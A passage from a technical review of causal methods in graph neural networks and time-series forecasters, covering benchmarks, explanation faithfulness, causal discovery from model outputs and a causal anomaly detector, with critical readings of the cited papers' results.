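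CAL also raised the accuracy of all three networks on all eight real datasets. On the six datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks, the gains were at most 1.4 points, and most were smaller than the standard deviation between folds. Sui and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the real data contain shifts between training and test sets. But CAL also helped GCN and GAT on unbiased artificial data, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the data contained a shortcut.

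Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers stopped pairing the vectors at random, but it stayed above that of a plain GCN. Their evidence for the explanations is pictures in which the highest scores fall almost entirely on the planted shapes or on the strokes of handwritten digits.

DIR, which Yingxin Wu and colleagues published in 2022, also combines the selected part of one graph with the remainders of others. It treats each remainder as a separate condition and minimises the average error plus a penalty on how much the error varies between conditions. The penalty reflects the idea that a true cause should predict the label equally well whatever surrounds it. Suppose one candidate part gives errors of 0.1 and 0.5 with two different remainders, and another gives 0.3 with both. Both average 0.3, but DIR selects the second because its error doesn't vary.

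### Planting shortcuts of different strengths

*Rethinking Causal Relationships Learning in Graph Neural Networks* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduces CRCG, a dataset for finding out when such methods help. It has 25 types of subgraph, four ways of joining them and 25 ways of generating node features, which allow 3,750 combinations, compared with 36 in the dataset that DIR's designers used. The researchers choose which parts determine the label and how often a shortcut appears with those parts in training, and they remove that correlation from the test data.

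They compared ordinary training with DIR and three other methods designed to isolate causes or remove shortcuts, using the same underlying GNN for all of them. Each percentage in the column headings is the probability that the shortcut appears when the cause is present. The first column comes from a separate experiment, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method (accuracy, %) | No shortcut or noise | 5% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
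|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.33 | 34.21 | 25.94 | 23.15 | 22.62 |
| DIR | 46.80 | 38.54 | 27.15 | 24.68 | 20.71 |
| CIGA | 43.18 | 45.16 | 26.06 | 23.05 | 19.76 |
| RCGRL | 52.72 | 34.94 | 24.83 | 23.51 | 21.26 |
| DISC | 45.60 | 41.25 | 37.00 | 33.50 | 23.60 |

Without a shortcut, the causal methods had no clear advantage over ordinary training, beating it in six of twelve comparisons across three levels of noise. With a weak shortcut, all of them beat ordinary training, but when the shortcut's strength reached 40%, only DISC had a large lead. At 100%, the shortcut is present whenever the cause is, so the training data provide little basis for choosing between them, and three of the four methods did worse than ordinary training.

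Other kinds of shortcut produced different rankings. When the researchers varied the complexity of the relation between shortcut and cause, ASAP, which has no causal component, beat ordinary training by 5 to 7 points and also beat every causal method except DISC. When they varied the size of the shortcut instead, ASAP did 3 to 9 points worse than ordinary training.

Gao, Yao and colleagues prove that when a shortcut is present, minimising the training error is not enough to recover the causal effect. Minimising it would be enough if someone could set the shortcut to each of its possible values. Existing methods replace this intervention with an assumption about how shortcuts differ from causes, and they help only where that assumption holds for the data.

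The researchers' own remedy, R-CAM, also relies on an assumption. It emphasises features that recur in graphs with the same true label, and suppresses features that graphs correctly assigned to a class share with graphs wrongly assigned to it. With the shortcut at 40%, R-CAM raised CIGA's accuracy from 26.06% to 36.03% and DIR's from 27.15% to 30.10%, but improved ordinary training by only 0.01 points.

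### Treating part of a graph as one variable

In *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference in Graph Representation Learning* (April 2026), Gao, Li and colleagues raised the more basic objection that CAL and DIR treat the whole causal part as one variable and the rest as another, although each part contains many atoms and bonds that may affect one another.

Suppose the causal part contains a and b, and the remainder contains c and d. If a affects c, and d affects b, there is no loop among the four. After merging, the causal part and the remainder affect each other. No DAG can represent this, so the backdoor adjustment no longer has a sound basis. The paper proves only that merging breaks the assumptions of causal inference in certain cases, although its introduction says this happens "inevitably".

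The alternative is to treat every node and edge as a separate variable. Gao, Li and colleagues calculate a minimum number of interventions needed to model all the causal relations this way. For Citeseer, a standard dataset of scientific papers, that minimum is several thousand.

The researchers also prove that merging is safe under two conditions. First, a merged variable that directly causes the label must not contain both a cause and an effect of some other variable. Second, the label's direct causes must not be merged with anything else. They acknowledge that checking these conditions requires knowing some of the causal relations the method is supposed to find.

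To test the theory, the researchers generated artificial molecules and citation networks with known causes, and trained three causal methods and three ordinary GNNs until the models were almost always right. Adding shortcuts lowered accuracy, and holding the shortcuts fixed restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. But the researchers could hold them fixed only because they knew which parts were shortcuts. When they deliberately treated some shortcuts as causes, accuracy fell, and it fell further as they misassigned more of them.

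Training a network on only the causal parts of graphs evidently doesn't teach it to ignore the other parts, contrary to a common hope for these methods. In another of their experiments, networks trained this way did well on similar test graphs, but accuracy dropped sharply when 70% confounding data was added.

Their remedy, REC, multiplies each node's representation by a learned number between 0 and 1, and removes more as training proceeds. It raised average accuracy in 41 of 42 combinations of method and dataset and left the other unchanged, although many gains were smaller than the variation between runs. REC is also trained to reduce the prediction error, so there is no evident reason why it would remove a shortcut that predicts the label well. On the artificial molecules, an ordinary GIN with REC reached 55.9%, compared with 52.0% for DIR with REC.

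### Why a minimal explanation can score zero

Many self-explainable GNNs penalize the size of the selected part to keep the explanation short. According to *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, a network that already predicts every label correctly can minimize this penalty only by selecting the smallest part of the graph that gives the same prediction by itself. The paper calls this part a trivial explanation.

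Take a network that answers whether a graph contains any edge, and give it a triangle. The smallest piece that produces "yes" is a single edge. The two parts of the faithfulness score are

sufficiency = exp(−q) and necessity = 1 − exp(−p)

where q is the share of changes to the rest of the graph that alter the prediction, and p is the share of changes to the explanation that alter it. Deleting the other two edges doesn't alter the answer, so q is 0 and sufficiency is 1. Deleting the highlighted edge leaves the other two, and the answer is still "yes", so p is 0 and necessity is 0. The harmonic mean of 1 and 0 is 0.

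The low score is a fair warning for someone who wants to know what would change the prediction. One could object that the measure is too strict, because the single edge is a perfectly good reason for answering "yes", yet the explanation would have to include the whole triangle to get the best possible score. An explanation could also mislead such a reader about a molecule with two NO₂ groups, because highlighting only one of them wrongly suggests that removing it would make the molecule safe.

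The paper's second result, that networks with different rules can have the same trivial explanations, is harder to dismiss. Suppose another network predicts whether every node has an edge. Its smallest explanation for the triangle is also a single edge, and it has the same trivial explanations as the first network for every graph on which they agree. A reader therefore can't use these explanations to tell which rule a network follows. If a graph has one edge and one isolated node, the second network outputs "no". Any of the three nodes by itself also gives "no", so the network may highlight any of them, even though a reader would expect the isolated node.

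Trivial explanations work better when the label depends on whether the graph contains a particular pattern, such as an NO₂ group. The smallest explanation for a graph with the pattern is the pattern itself, which guarantees the prediction whatever else the graph contains. The proof also assumes that the network selects or rejects each edge outright. It covers only methods that penalise the size or information content of the explanation, so it doesn't apply directly to CAL or DIR.

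The paper's remedy is to add a simple linear rule based on node features, so that the selected subgraph only has to explain the structure. One task is to decide whether a graph has both a cycle and at least two red nodes. On two test sets that differed from the training data, the rule raised the accuracy of one network, SMGNN, from 55% to 93% and from 75% to 98%. But on one version of a pattern-finding task, it lowered accuracy from 62% to 43%. On five real datasets, it made little difference to accuracy.

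### Explanations unrelated to the prediction

An explanation can also fail in a worse way, by having nothing to do with how the model infers the label. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many self-explainable GNNs can give such explanations while predicting as well as possible.

For example, a selector could examine the whole molecule, work out the label, and then highlight a carbon atom for "mutagenic" and a hydrogen atom for "safe". The classifier could then read the label from the type of atom, and the NO₂ group would never appear in the explanation. CAL might have a similar problem, because its scores come from representations that already include information from neighbouring atoms.

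Azzolin and colleagues found that such explanations can arise in normal training, and that an attacker can plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. Most faithfulness measures can miss these explanations, so the researchers propose a new measure that detects them. Earlier, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) had found limitations in both the networks and the measures, and *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) had shown that an explanation can be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

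### Running a network on its own explanation

If an explanation contains everything that matters to a prediction, a network that receives only the explanation should highlight the same edges again. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, study why this often fails. They weight each edge by its importance score, run the same network again on the weighted graph, and compare the new scores with the old ones. Unlike a test of stability, this doesn't involve retraining the network.

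All four kinds of network tested, including CAL, gave different scores the second time. On an artificial dataset with planted patterns, the scores changed mostly for edges outside the pattern. This is fairly reassuring, since the edges inside the pattern determine the label.

Tai and colleagues trace the changes to message passing. A network scores an edge using the representations of its two nodes, which depend on the nodes' neighbours. Weighting the neighbouring edges changes those representations, and therefore the score. The researchers suggest that training gives some edges a firm signal that they matter or don't, while the scores of others still depend on their surroundings.

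They tested this idea by strengthening the size penalty in SMGNN. As the penalty grew, the scores of important edges also began to vary with those of their neighbours. Accuracy was 95–97% under weaker penalties but fell to 81% under the strongest. Forcing a network to produce very short explanations can therefore make both the explanations and the predictions worse.

The same study directly compares CAL's explanations with those of other models. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that an edge in the known or annotated cause scores higher than an edge outside it. GAT has ordinary attention and no causal component, SMGNN penalises the size of the explanation, and GSAT limits the information in it.

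| Dataset | GAT | CAL | SMGNN | GSAT | CAL after Self-Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs (artificial) | 99.31 | 98.64 | 99.32 | 99.30 | 98.71 |
| 3MR (molecules) | 97.25 | 96.25 | 97.00 | 98.38 | 97.74 |
| Benzene (molecules) | 83.51 | 77.64 | 84.38 | 90.66 | 79.12 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 91.71 | 96.39 | 98.12 | 99.01 | 96.88 |

CAL scored lowest on three of the four datasets, below plain attention. It also did worst on Benzene and Mutagenicity in a faithfulness test of whether the explanation alone preserves the prediction. The differences are small on some datasets, but there is no sign here that CAL's imitation of an intervention produces better explanations.

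The last column shows the effect of the remedy, Self-Denoising, which lowers the score of any edge that changed between the two runs:

new score = first score × (1 − η × change)

with negative results set to zero. Suppose an important edge scores 0.8 and then 0.78, while an unimportant one scores 0.9 and then 0.5. With η at 1, the new scores are 0.784 and 0.54, so the important edge now ranks first.

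Self-Denoising improved agreement with the known or annotated causes in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 3.9 points, and added only 4% to 6% to the computation. Its effect on faithfulness was mixed, and on Mutagenicity it made the explanations of both GAT and CAL less faithful. An unstable edge with a high first score did contribute to the original prediction, so removing it brings the explanation closer to the annotated causes but may make it a less accurate account of how the network made that prediction.

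One way to address this is to retrain the classifier on the cleaned explanations so that it uses them. When Tai and colleagues did this for ten rounds, accuracy rose in every case except one where it was already 100%, and CAL's accuracy on the artificial dataset rose from 91.9% to 99.8%. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than from the cleaned explanations.

### Scoring explanations by generalisation

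*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes another test, based on the idea that if an explanation identifies the true cause, a new network that relies on it should do better on data unlike the training data. The test compares a network trained normally with one trained with a penalty for sensitivity to nodes outside the explanation. The score is the second network's percentage improvement over the first on the unfamiliar data, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% gives a score of 5.

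They trained 11,200 networks on two artificial and two molecular datasets, which they divided by properties such as molecular weight. They applied the test to eight methods that explain a network after it is trained, not to built-in explanations like CAL's. They first checked the test on the correct explanations. In the main results, which use GAT, the correct explanations all scored above zero, from 0.01 to 10.58.

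The explanation methods did less well. Many scored exactly zero on the artificial graphs with planted triangles. The researchers reduce each method's output to its most common pattern and mark every match. Here the pattern was often just three nodes in a row, which matched almost everywhere and left no nodes to penalise. A zero may therefore reflect this matching step more than the quality of the explanation. On one molecular dataset, even the correct explanations scored below zero in two cases when the network was a GIN.

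The reported scores are also too favourable, because for each part of the data, the researchers report the highest score across the remaining parts. If an explanation made no real difference and its three scores were −2, 0 and 3 by chance, the reported result would be 3.

Even an unbiased version would measure something other than faithfulness. A high score suggests that the explanation marks features that remain useful when conditions change, but the original network might have ignored those features. In that case, the explanation would describe the molecules more accurately than it describes the network.

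### Correcting the explanations

People can also use explanations to find shortcuts and then train the network not to use them. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system in which an expert marks the nodes that a network should rely on. Further training then penalises the share of the network's sensitivity that falls on the other nodes.

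They tested it on artificial graphs where a pattern determines which of two classes a graph belongs to, but a brightly coloured node also indicates the class in the training data. Without corrections, four kinds of GNN were 51% to 60% accurate on test graphs without the coloured node, where guessing would give 50%. With corrections for every training graph, the networks were 71% to 74% accurate. The standard deviations were 18 to 21 points, which suggests that the corrections worked well in some runs and hardly at all in others. On images of digits with coloured patches as shortcuts, corrections helped three of the four networks.

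Correcting every graph would take experts a long time, so Younesian and colleagues also tried correcting less than 20% of them. They favour graphs where the explanation is most concentrated on a few nodes, since a network may be most confident when it has found a shortcut. This selection method beat random choice in four of eight comparisons, which is no better than chance.

The corrections in these experiments came from the known answers, whereas real experts would make mistakes. The method also depends on faithful explanations. If the network relies on a coloured node but its explanation highlights something else, an expert cannot notice the shortcut. Younesian and colleagues plan to study how much this matters.

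## Leaving the network unconstrained and learning a causal graph of its behaviour

The corrections in the previous section are applied to a trained network to find what it relies on. Several research groups go further by training a network with no causal constraint, then learning a causal graph from its predictions. If this works, nobody has to find the right graph before training, and a wrong graph can't reduce the network's accuracy.

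### A graph of the world and a graph of the model

In 2019, Winkler and colleagues studied a commercial network that detects skin cancer in close-up photographs. They compared images of the same lesions with and without violet skin markings and found that the markings significantly affected how likely the network was to classify a lesion as cancerous. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser use this case in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) to argue for checking what a network relies on before deploying it.

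A causal graph of the world has no arrow from ink to cancer, and the two may go together only because doctors tend to mark lesions that look suspicious. A causal graph of the network has an arrow from ink to the prediction. It shows whether washing off the ink would change the network's output, but finding out whether that would lower the patient's risk of cancer requires the graph of the world. A reader who confused the two graphs could conclude from the network's graph that ink causes cancer, and a hospital that saw only the graph of the world would miss the network's fault.

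A causal graph of the network is also easier to test than one of the world, where nobody can rerun a patient's life without a tumour to see what changes. Anyone with access to the network can edit a photograph and run the network on the edited version.

### Causal discovery on a network's output

Sani and colleagues designed their method for cases where edited images are hard to make. It needs only the network's outputs and a set of features that people have labelled, such as the shape of a bird's wing. An auditor can therefore apply it to a proprietary network without seeing inside. The method treats the output as one more variable and runs FCI (Fast Causal Inference), a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden confounders, with the rule that the output can't cause the features. The edges that FCI draws have three meanings:

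- An ordinary arrow from a feature to the output means that the feature is a cause of the output.
- A double-headed arrow means that a hidden common cause links the two, and the feature is not a cause.
- An arrow that starts with a small circle means that the feature may be a cause, but FCI can't rule out a hidden common cause.

Sani and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles. The label was positive 38% of the time for images with neither a vertical bar nor a circle, 78% with only a circle, and 88% with only a vertical bar. Rectangles had no effect on the label, but they were more common in images with circles. A network trained on the pixels was 81% accurate. The researchers then left circles out of the list of features to imitate incomplete labelling of the features. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the output and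 drew a double-headed arrow between rectangles and the output, a sign of the missing circles. Adding rectangles to the images and rerunning the network would have directly tested whether rectangles affect its output, but the researchers don't report doing this.

They also analysed two networks trained on real images, repeating the discovery step on resampled data to see which edges were stable. For a bird classifier, the possible causes with the most stable edges were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, they were fluid around the lung, partial collapse of the lung, and infiltration. The researchers find these results reassuring but note that they have no expertise in birds or lungs.

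The X-ray result is weaker than it looks. The 119 healthy images were chosen because the radiologist had reported "no findings", so none of them showed any of the seven labelled findings. Any finding common among the pneumonia patients would therefore correlate with a prediction of pneumonia, even if the network relied on something else, such as the patient's position. The stability figures also count arrows with a circle, which leave that possibility open. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which also uses FCI, treats its graphs as candidate hypotheses, and that seems the right way to read the X-ray graphs too.

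Labelled features have an advantage over pixel-based explanations. When Sani and colleagues ran SHAP on the bird classifier, it highlighted regions of the image, but a highlighted wing doesn't show whether the wing's shape or its pattern mattered.

### Clamping the inputs of a forecaster

With access to the network, researchers can experiment on it instead of inferring causes from its past outputs. Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, do this for networks that forecast time series. They set one variable to an extreme value at one time step, leave everything else unchanged, and record how far each forecast moves:

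influence of i on j after t steps = |forecast of j with i clamped − ordinary forecast of j|

Suppose clamping the rain on Monday moves the river forecast by 1 on Tuesday, 3 on Wednesday and 2 on Thursday. The arrow from rain to river then has strength 3 and a lag of two days.

Nearly every clamp moves every forecast a little, so the method needs a rule for how many arrows to keep. Redden and colleagues add the strongest arrows one by one and score each graph with

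Σⱼ [n log(errorⱼ) + λ kⱼ log(n)]

where n is the number of time points, kⱼ is the number of arrows into variable j, and errorⱼ is the network's squared error when it receives only those inputs. A lower score is better. They set λ to 0.4, so with 100 time points each extra arrow costs 0.4 × log(100) = 1.84, and it is worth keeping only if it cuts the error by about 1.8%.

They tested the method on simulated data with known graphs. Their results include the closest thing to a direct comparison between constrained and probed networks. The cMLP and cLSTM are versions of two standard networks, trained to use few inputs. CausalFormer is a Transformer built for causal discovery, with its own procedure for extracting a graph. The table shows average F1 scores for the arrows.

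| Data | cMLP | MLP, probed | cLSTM | LSTM, probed | CausalFormer | CausalFormer, probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans (5–50 variables) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Lorenz96 (10 variables) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Diamond | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mediator | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| V-structure | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
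| Fork | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The probed LSTM beat its constrained counterpart on all six kinds of data, and the probed MLP did so on four. But the models in each pair differ in more than the constraint. Causal-INSIGHT keeps at most one arrow between any two variables, which suits the last four systems because none of them has influence in both directions.

The Lorenz96 scores are also less impressive than they seem. Each variable in that system depends on itself and three others, so 40 of the 100 possible arrows are real. A graph with every arrow would score 0.57, and the probed MLP and LSTM both scored lower. When Redden and colleagues randomly shuffled the influence values before building the graph, the Lorenz96 score dropped only slightly, so much of it must come from the rule for choosing the number of arrows. Shuffling lowered the scores substantially on the larger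 brain-scan datasets, which is better evidence that the clamping itself provides information.

Applying clamping to CausalFormer raised the share of correct lags by a median of 0.30, but the gain in F1 was small and not statistically significant.

Redden and colleagues describe their graphs as "model-implied" and don't claim that the graphs show the causes in the world. Yet they score the graphs against the causes in the simulated world. A low score could mean that the probe identified the network's dependencies incorrectly, or that it identified them correctly but the network relied on the wrong variables. Testing the probe on a forecaster whose equations are known would distinguish between these explanations. Clamping one variable at a time can also miss inputs that matter only in combination, as the researchers acknowledge.

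### Reading lagged causes from a transformer

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, make a stronger claim, that the graph of a good enough forecaster is also the graph of the world. They prove that a past value x is a direct cause of the next value of Y exactly when

average of (∂ log p(next Y | past) / ∂x)² > 0

x is a cause of Y if changing it slightly, with the rest of the past fixed, changes the distribution of Y. Suppose the next river level is half of today's soil moisture plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The quantity is 0.5² / 1 = 0.25 for soil moisture, and 0 for rain that affects the river only through soil moisture.

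The proof makes four familiar assumptions: hidden variables create no false dependence, no cause acts within a single time step, the network's input goes back far enough in time, and no effects cancel. The result holds because, under these assumptions, the variables that are useful for prediction are the causes. It applies to any model that fits the distribution well, not just transformers, and a convolutional network did about as well in many of the experiments.

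To extract a graph, Wang and colleagues train an ordinary forecasting transformer and apply layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the layers and divides each prediction among the inputs. They score each input by the average size of its shares and keep the highest-scoring inputs for each variable. As a check, they move each input by one standard deviation, and the resulting changes in the forecasts correlate strongly with the scores. Raw attention weights are unreliable in deep transformers because each layer mixes information from many inputs.

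The table compares F1 scores with those of three dedicated discovery methods. DYNOTEARS adapts NOTEARS to time series, and VAR-LiNGAM assumes linear equations with non-Gaussian noise.

| Simulated data | Transformer | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM | PCMCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
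| Linear, graph changes between five periods | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Linear, 10 hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The transformer does about as well as the best methods on linear data, and much better on nonlinear data and when the graph changes over time. The other three methods all ran in linear versions, so they were unlikely to do well on nonlinear data, but two nonlinear methods also did much worse than the transformer there.

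The comparison with PCMCI is unfair. With 100 variables and five lags there are 50,000 possible arrows, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would accept about 2,500 false ones. On the linear data, PCMCI found every true arrow but made 2,500 errors, most of which a stricter threshold would have removed. The transformer's scores imply that the researchers kept three arrows per variable, which is the average number in the simulations. On the nonlinear data, PCMCI found 80% of the true arrows and the transformer found 60%.

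The same rule explains the fall from 0.95 to 0.60 with hidden variables. Keeping three arrows per variable gives 30 among the ten observed variables, but the figures from Wang and colleagues imply that only about 13 are true. The transformer found all the true ones, so its precision of 0.44 is the highest the rule allows. The test therefore can't show how much harm the hidden variables did, although Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to spurious links that the transformer learns because it can't represent hidden causes.

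Results are closer on CausalTime, the benchmark on which Mask2Cause scored between 0.68 and 0.90. The table reports the same recovery score, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMCI | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| CUTS+ | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| JRNGC-F | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Transformer, graph read afterwards | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Small two-layer network, graph read afterwards | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

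The full transformer needs more data, so for this test Wang and colleagues cut it down to one layer and penalised it for being sensitive to many inputs. It was therefore not entirely unconstrained. This small network did best on one of the three datasets, and JRNGC-F, a neural Granger method, did best on the other two.

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, reached the opposite conclusion about forecasters. They multiplied a network's output weights by its input weights and read the product as a graph. On Lorenz96, the graph from a modern sequence model scored 0.72, while PCMCI scored 0.99 and a simple Granger test scored 0.98. A plain linear network matched or beat the sequence model on all six of their synthetic datasets.

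The two papers don't contradict each other as directly as their titles suggest. Multiplying the outer weights ignores what the network computes between them, which Wang and colleagues' method takes into account. Lade and colleagues' networks also forecast worse than Lasso, a sparse linear regression, in every test in one set of 48, and the theorem gives no guarantee for networks that forecast poorly. Lade and colleagues' results still show that a graph read from a network can be much worse than one from a test on the data that takes little computation.

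### A graph of features inside a language model

The methods so far treat the network as a function from inputs to outputs. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) instead try to draw a causal graph of the activity inside GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. They record the activity of its twelfth layer on 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes this activity using a few features at a time, to represent each question with 256 features, of which 13 are active. They take the 64 most frequently active features and fit a linear model in which each feature is a weighted sum of the others, penalising loops with the same function as NOTEARS. The resulting graphs have 226 to 260 arrows.

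To test a graph, they set one feature to zero and calculate the average change in the features its arrows point to. The Causal Fidelity Score compares the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows to 20 random ones:

score = average of (effect of chosen feature ÷ effect of random feature)

The formula counts any effect below 0.001 in the denominator as 0.001, and caps each ratio at 10.

| How the 20 features were chosen | Score |
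|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows | 5.65 |
| Most variable activity | 3.38 |
| Strongest activity | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

The features chosen using the graph score far above chance, but Meherab and colleagues calculate the effects from the fitted linear model and never rerun GPT-2 with a feature switched off. In the linear model, the effect of removing a feature is its activity multiplied by the weights of its outgoing arrows, so features with strong outgoing arrows score well mainly by definition.

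The cap inflates the contrast further. If a chosen feature has an effect of 0.6 and a random one 0.2, the ratio is 3. If the random feature has no outgoing arrows, its effect is zero and the ratio is capped at 10. Meherab and colleagues report that this happened often. If half the pairs hit the cap, the other half would need an average ratio of only 1.3 to produce the published score. They regard the score as a lower bound because of the cap, but it could well be lower in the cleaner version they suggest, which draws the random features only from those with outgoing arrows.

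They also tried a random graph, which scored close to 1, the level expected by chance. This control also doesn't test whether the learned arrows describe GPT-2. If the random graph only chose which features to remove, its random choices guaranteed a score near 1. If it also supplied the arrows, nearly every feature would have had a few of them, and the chosen features would have differed little from the rest.

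Dropping the penalty on loops lowered the score from 5.65 to 4.2. Meherab and colleagues take this as a sign that acyclicity helps recover a plausible causal order. But all the features come from the same layer, which the model computes in one step from the layers below. Switching off one feature in layer 12 can't change another in that layer, so the true graph of direct effects among them has no arrows. The learned arrows must reflect shared causes in the question or in earlier layers.

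The highest score, 5.77, was for the LogiQA dataset. According to the paper's chart, the prompts from this dataset were almost empty, because it stores the context of each question separately. If GPT-2 received only those prompts, there was hardly any reasoning for the graph to describe.

### What remains for the constraint to do

On simulated time series, a causal graph extracted from an ordinary forecasting model can be about as accurate as one built into the network during training, so the graph's accuracy alone is a weak reason to constrain the network.

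A better reason is that a constraint can guarantee which inputs a network uses. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* shows with an example why probing can't guarantee this.

That paper, from July 2026, compares two forecasters of a series in which each value is always a fixed multiple of the one before. Suppose the multiple is one half:

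forecaster A = day 2

forecaster B = day 2 + (day 2 − ½ × day 1)

On real data the bracketed term is always zero, so the two forecasters make the same predictions. If day 1 is 4 and day 2 is 2, both predict 2. But if a faulty sensor records day 1 as 0, A still predicts 2, while B predicts 4.

A method that uses only recorded inputs and outputs, as FCI does, can't distinguish A from B. A method that changes day 1 by itself will find an arrow from day 1 in B. The paper tested eight attribution methods, including SHAP and several based on gradients, and all eight gave day 1 some importance in B. It counts this as an error, on the grounds that two models that agree on all real data should receive the same explanation. An engineer worried about faulty sensors would want exactly that arrow. The graph of a model therefore depends on the probing method, and the right method depends on which changes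 the reader cares about. (The theorem of Wang and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming that the data fill a whole region, so that no input is a fixed multiple of another.)

A hard mask that removes day 1 rules out forecaster B, whatever the sensors do later. Probing can't guarantee this, because it covers only the inputs that someone tried. Extracted graphs also simplify the network. Sani and colleagues call theirs an intentionally coarse approximation, because the network computes its output from pixels.

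But this defence of the constraint applies only to networks such as CASTLE+, whose masks block inputs. In the wildfire network and CGB, every variable still reaches the prediction. The guarantee also comes from the mask, so it would hold even if the graph behind the mask were false. Finally, a mask needs a separate input to block. The skin-cancer network received pixels, with no column for ink, so its designers could not have deleted an arrow from ink to the diagnosis, and someone had to find the problem by experiment.

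Direct comparisons of the two approaches are still partial. Redden and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compare constrained and probed networks on the same data, but only on the accuracy of the graphs. In their climate study, Kühbacher and colleagues compared what the networks relied on, but they didn't learn a causal graph from the unconstrained ones. A fuller test would train the same network with and without a learned graph, probe both versions, and compare their predictions, graphs and responses to unfamiliar inputs.

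Designers can also combine the approaches. *Transforming Causality* (2025) lets users mask any links they know are not causal, then reads a graph from the gradients of the trained transformer. Probing is useful even for a strictly masked network because it can show which of the permitted inputs the network uses.

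## Whether a causal graph helps people find faults and make decisions

We can also judge a causal graph by whether it helps someone do a job. Finding the source of a fault is a good test because the true source is often on record. Psychologists have measured whether causal diagrams improve everyday decisions, and a few researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior or catch its mistakes.

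### A fault detector that sees only causes

*Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso, 2026) describes CGT, a Transformer that combines a hard mask with the kind of clamping from the previous section. CGT forecasts many sensor readings or server metrics at once and raises an alarm when the actual values are improbable.

The researchers build the graph by running PCMCI on the training data with lags of up to seven steps. They correct for the number of tests, repeat the search on five resampled versions of the data, and keep a link only if it appears in at least 60% of them. Few links remain, with 42 among the 19 metrics of ASD, a dataset from application servers, 35 among the 38 metrics of SMD, another server dataset, and 533 among the 51 signals of the SWaT water plant.

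Each variable has its own forecasting block, and a mask sets every input to zero unless it comes from one of that variable's parents. The mask restricts which variables a block can use more tightly than which lags. By the paper's formula, a link with a lag of three steps includes 30 readings of the parent, from four to 33 steps ago. SMD has fewer links than metrics, so at least three of its metrics have no permitted inputs, and their masked forecasts can't respond to any readings.

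A second branch can use all the variables, but it contributes only about 2% of the anomaly score. CGT reduces that share further if shuffling the non-parent inputs changes the score too much.

Each forecast is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the surprise of a reading x is

½ log(2πσ²) + (x − μ)² / 2σ²

If the forecast is 50 with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 51 has a surprise of 1.7 and a reading of 58 has a surprise of 9.6. CGT averages the surprise over all variables and compares the result with a threshold that adapts to recent data.

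CGT can trace an alarm to a variable in two ways. It can rank the variables by surprise, relative to what is normal for each. If a pump fails and the flow downstream drops, the pump should rank first, because the forecast for the flow already accounts for the pump's readings and so the drop is unsurprising. CGT can also replace each variable's past readings in turn with their usual value and recompute the total score. The variable whose replacement lowers the score the most is the main suspected source of the alarm.

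### Detection and attribution scores

Khosravinia and colleagues compared CGT with eight other detectors, none of which uses a causal graph. The table includes the strongest of them and GDN, the GNN that learns its graph from forecast error. The last two columns show how well each method finds the variables that annotators marked as anomalous. For example, if the annotators marked two variables, the score is the share of those two that the method ranks in its top two.

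| Detector | Alarm F1, ASD (%) | Alarm F1, SMD (%) | Alarm F1, SWaT (%) | Variables found, ASD (%) | Variables found, SMD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 95.8 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| USAD (autoencoder) | 88.1 | 94.9 | 81.4 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| TranAD (Transformer) | 89.4 | 94.7 | 81.6 | 53.7 | 49.8 |
| CGT, ranking by surprise | 96.2 | 95.3 | 83.9 | 57.5 | 53.9 |
| CGT, clamping | same | same | same | 60.2 | 57.2 |

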